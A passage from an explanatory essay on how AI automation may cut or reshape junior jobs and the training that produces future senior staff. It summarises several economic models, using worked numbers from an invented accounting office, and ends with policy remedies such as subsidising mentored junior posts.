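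Junior hiring may swing sharply before the hierarchy returns to its old shape. When AI makes everyone more productive, the firm still has its seniors, who can now do most of the work, so it hires very few juniors. It then runs short of seniors and has to hire a large group of juniors. In another simulation, the number of juniors falls from 43 to 1, jumps back to 40 and eventually settles at about 30. Friebel and colleagues call people who look for a first job while hiring is low a "lost cohort".

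These swings depend heavily on how long a period lasts. In that simulation, 41% of seniors leave between one period and the next, which would take five years if 10% left each year. With the annual rates from the example, the model produces swings only if a senior is more than nine times as productive as a junior. If the firm sets its junior hiring only once every five years, that threshold falls to about 2.2 times. A firm that reviews its hiring every year should therefore adjust fairly smoothly, unless training takes so long that the firm notices a shortage too late.

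Friebel and colleagues also assume that the amount of work is fixed. When they let new firms enter and customers respond strongly to lower prices, the sequence reverses. Junior hiring booms first, because new firms can't find enough experienced people, and freezes later, when those juniors qualify.

Friebel and colleagues compare their model with US job postings from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. After 2022, postings for people with up to two years' experience fell relative to postings for people with six or more, in both technology and finance. More firms also posted no junior jobs at all. Friebel and colleagues think a lasting fall in this ratio looks more like faster learning than higher productivity, though they present the comparison as descriptive. However, a temporary hiring freeze could easily last three years. Postings also count the people a firm wants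 to recruit, while the model's ratio counts the people it employs.

### Why a firm may train too few people

A firm that sees a shortage coming may still stop hiring juniors because other firms can hire the people it trains, a problem identified by the economist Gary Becker. *The AI Becker problem*, in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, gives the example of Goldman Sachs spending millions on training analysts whom JPMorgan could then recruit. There is some evidence that this happens. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites Emanuel and co-authors' finding that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code and were also more likely to leave for better jobs.

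Suppose that training a junior at the invented accounting office takes $40,000 of senior time and makes her worth $20,000 a year more to any accounting firm. That extra value would cover the training in two years, but a rival that spent nothing on training can offer her most of the $20,000, so the office must match the offer or lose her. Every office would gain if they all trained juniors, but each would gain more by letting the others pay for the training.

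Juniors usually pay for their own training by accepting less than their work is worth. A junior who does $60,000 of routine work a year for a $50,000 salary covers $40,000 of training in four years. If AI cuts the value of that work to $50,000, she can pay for training only if she can live on a salary below $50,000.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) model how juniors trade work for training. Juniors have no money to pay for training in advance and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so seniors teach them gradually to give them a reason to stay. AI takes over the basic work that juniors used to do in exchange for training, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes advanced trainees more valuable too.

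The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio. This is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid until she is fully trained, and both sides discount future income at 10% a year. She stays only if finishing her training is worth at least as much to her as leaving now with what she already knows. The slowest teaching that keeps her makes her output grow by 10% a year. If training lasts T years, she must therefore start at e^(−0.1T) of full output, and the senior's gain, measured in years of a fully trained person's output, is:

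Gain = T × e^(−0.1T)

A longer training period gives the senior more years of her work but means she starts from a lower level. The gain is greatest at ten years, when she starts at 1/e, or 37%, of full output. AI makes no difference to this plan as long as she can outperform it at that level. If it raises the minimum useful level above 37%, her training has to start higher and finish sooner:

| Leverage ratio | Length of training | Senior's gain, in years of full output |
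|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.5 |

In this version, crossing the threshold does little harm at first. The gain from training someone falls steeply only when AI gets close to the level of a fully trained person, and training stops once the gain no longer covers the cost of recruiting and supervision.

*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) describes how this could work in a law firm. Junior associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they also finish training sooner, so the partners profit from them for less time. One remedy is for trainees to agree to lower pay for a period after they qualify. Rayo prefers better university teaching of general principles, so that graduates can already do things AI can't do alone.

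### Losses without fewer junior jobs

Training could suffer even if every junior still found work. In Ide's model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and a novice acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for. Each expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done by machines and several novices. When machines take over more of it, the best experts need fewer novices. The remaining novices go to weaker experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone, so they acquire less skill.

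Output rises at once, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are in business. But fewer people have learned from the best experts, so the next generation is less skilled than it would have been. Growth from one period to the next depends on how many novices each expert teaches:

Output growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ measures how common exceptional skill is. In Ide's example, θ is 0.5, and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth then falls from about 30% to 10% per period. Output rises by 68% at first, but after three periods it is no higher than it would have been without automation, and after four it is 16% lower. The discount rate Ide uses implies periods of about ten years, so the loss would take decades to appear. These values illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

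Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their skills, because a lender couldn't repossess them. The most they can offer is to work for free. An expert whose novices already work for free has no reason to consider what those novices would have gone on to earn, and may automate their work even when doing so makes society worse off.

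The result can reverse if automation saves experts a lot of time. An expert who needs fewer novices on each project but runs many more projects may end up teaching more people. Ide thinks the falls in junior employment so far look more like displacement, but no study he cites tracks whether displaced juniors have moved to weaker firms. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of shock. Oyer found that economists who entered a poor academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found that young people in Spain who started at larger firms had persistently higher earnings.

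*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automation can reduce output in the long run even if workers can borrow freely and markets work perfectly. The argument depends on when people get paid. Suppose an accounting career pays $40,000 a year in its junior half and $60,000 in its senior half. If machines can do the junior work for $36,000, junior pay falls to that level. If juniors' share of the work is 40%, senior pay rises to about $64,400 under the paper's formula. Total pay is slightly higher, but the loss comes first. If people value senior pay at two-thirds of its amount because it is far off, the career is now worth about $78,900 to them instead of $80,000. Some will choose work that needs no experience instead, which will eventually leave fewer seniors.

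This happens only when automation saves little. If machines could do the junior work for $20,000, senior pay would rise to about $95,000 and the career would be worth $83,500. People who are already senior gain in both cases, because they get the higher senior pay and never had to accept the lower junior pay.

Asriyan and colleagues find support for the mechanism in data on US industrial robots. In industries where robots mainly replaced junior tasks, employment fell more, workers' average age rose more, and pay rose more steeply with age. The evidence for generative AI is less complete. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell most for juniors, but found no rise for seniors.

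### What could make up for fewer juniors

The firm in the example can avoid a shortage in several ways. If it keeps hiring only six juniors a year, it can still maintain 40 seniors in the long run by doubling its promotion rate from 10% to 20%. Its hierarchy would then be permanently diamond-shaped, with 20 juniors and 40 seniors. It could also hire one senior a year from outside, or use AI for enough senior work that it needs only 30 seniors.

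There is little sign so far that juniors are moving up that much faster. The promotion rate at AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study rose by only about 4% from its earlier level, and the increase that Azar and colleagues found had disappeared by 2025. Faster promotion also doesn't necessarily mean faster learning, because a firm may promote people early when it has nobody else.

The evidence on learning is mixed. Friebel and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's customer-support study as a sign that AI can help people gain experience faster. They also cite an experiment by Bastani and co-authors in which school students did better at mathematics with AI but then did worse in exams without it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, software engineers also learned less when they had AI.

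A 2025 study at the trading company IG Group, by Vendraminelli and co-authors, also suggests that people need some related skill before AI can help them do an unfamiliar job well. Marketing staff with AI wrote articles almost as well as the web analysts who normally wrote them. Technology specialists, who had no training in writing, did 13% worse than both groups, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, a summary republished by the Shanghai university SUFE. But the study tested people working outside their own field and didn't follow juniors as they gained experience.

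AI might replace some of the help juniors get from colleagues, but learning from colleagues matters most at the start of a career. *How do Workers Learn?* (Ma, Nakab and Vidart) uses German and US data and finds that people learn less from co-workers as they gain experience.

One firm can rely on hiring from outside, but not every firm can, because somebody has to train the people they hire. Outsiders may also be less productive at first. In a version of Friebel and colleagues' model where seniors need to know the firm's own procedures and clients, firms prefer to promote their own staff, and a gap in junior hiring lowers a firm's later value.

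The last possibility is that firms will need fewer seniors. A quarter of the German managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people. But respondents also rated the importance of having a person review AI's output at an average of 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised work, and slightly higher for work that needed judgement. So firms will probably still want people with enough experience to spot mistakes.

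### Cutting junior jobs and rewriting them

Job redesign could harm training more than a hiring cut would, or not harm it at all. Suppose the firm keeps all 60 juniors but changes their work so that they learn half as fast, and the share it can promote each year falls from 10% to 5%. After ten years it has 33 seniors, compared with 41 if it had halved its hiring. Counting juniors would not reveal the problem. The redesign does more damage in this example because it slows every junior's progress at once, while a hiring cut reduces the number of juniors gradually.

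If people learn faster from the new work and the firm can promote 15% of juniors a year, it needs only 27 juniors to maintain 40 seniors. Better training could therefore also lead a firm to hire fewer juniors, so a fall in their number doesn't always mean the supply of seniors is at risk.

The effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. In an extension of his model, Ide finds that automating tasks that involve no real contact with an expert doesn't harm training. At the accounting office, a junior probably learns little from entering invoices but a lot from drafting a tax return and seeing what a senior corrects. If AI drafts the return and only the senior corrects it, the junior loses that lesson. She might still learn it if she checks the draft and then discusses it with the senior. Wang and colleagues score tasks by their exposure to AI, not by how much juniors learn from them, so their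 estimates of job redesign can't show whether juniors are losing these lessons.

New junior tasks could also help. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, assume that people learn more when they do a wider range of tasks. Cheaper technology takes tasks away from workers but also makes it profitable to create new ones, so it can increase or reduce learning overall.

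The model in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* can settle in a good state, where skilled people are plentiful, or a bad one, where they are scarce. Scarcity raises their wages, so firms automate more and the next generation learns less. The opposite happens when they are plentiful. Individual firms ignore their own effect on this process because workers can take their skills elsewhere in the industry. The paper proposes taxing the profits from automation and subsidising, at the same rate, what firms spend on maintaining a wide range of tasks.

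A simple subsidy for each junior hired would counter a hiring cut, but it would not help juniors whose remaining work teaches them little. Ide suggests subsidising junior posts that give access to good mentors. A government running such a scheme would need to know whom juniors work with and what they do, as well as how many have jobs.
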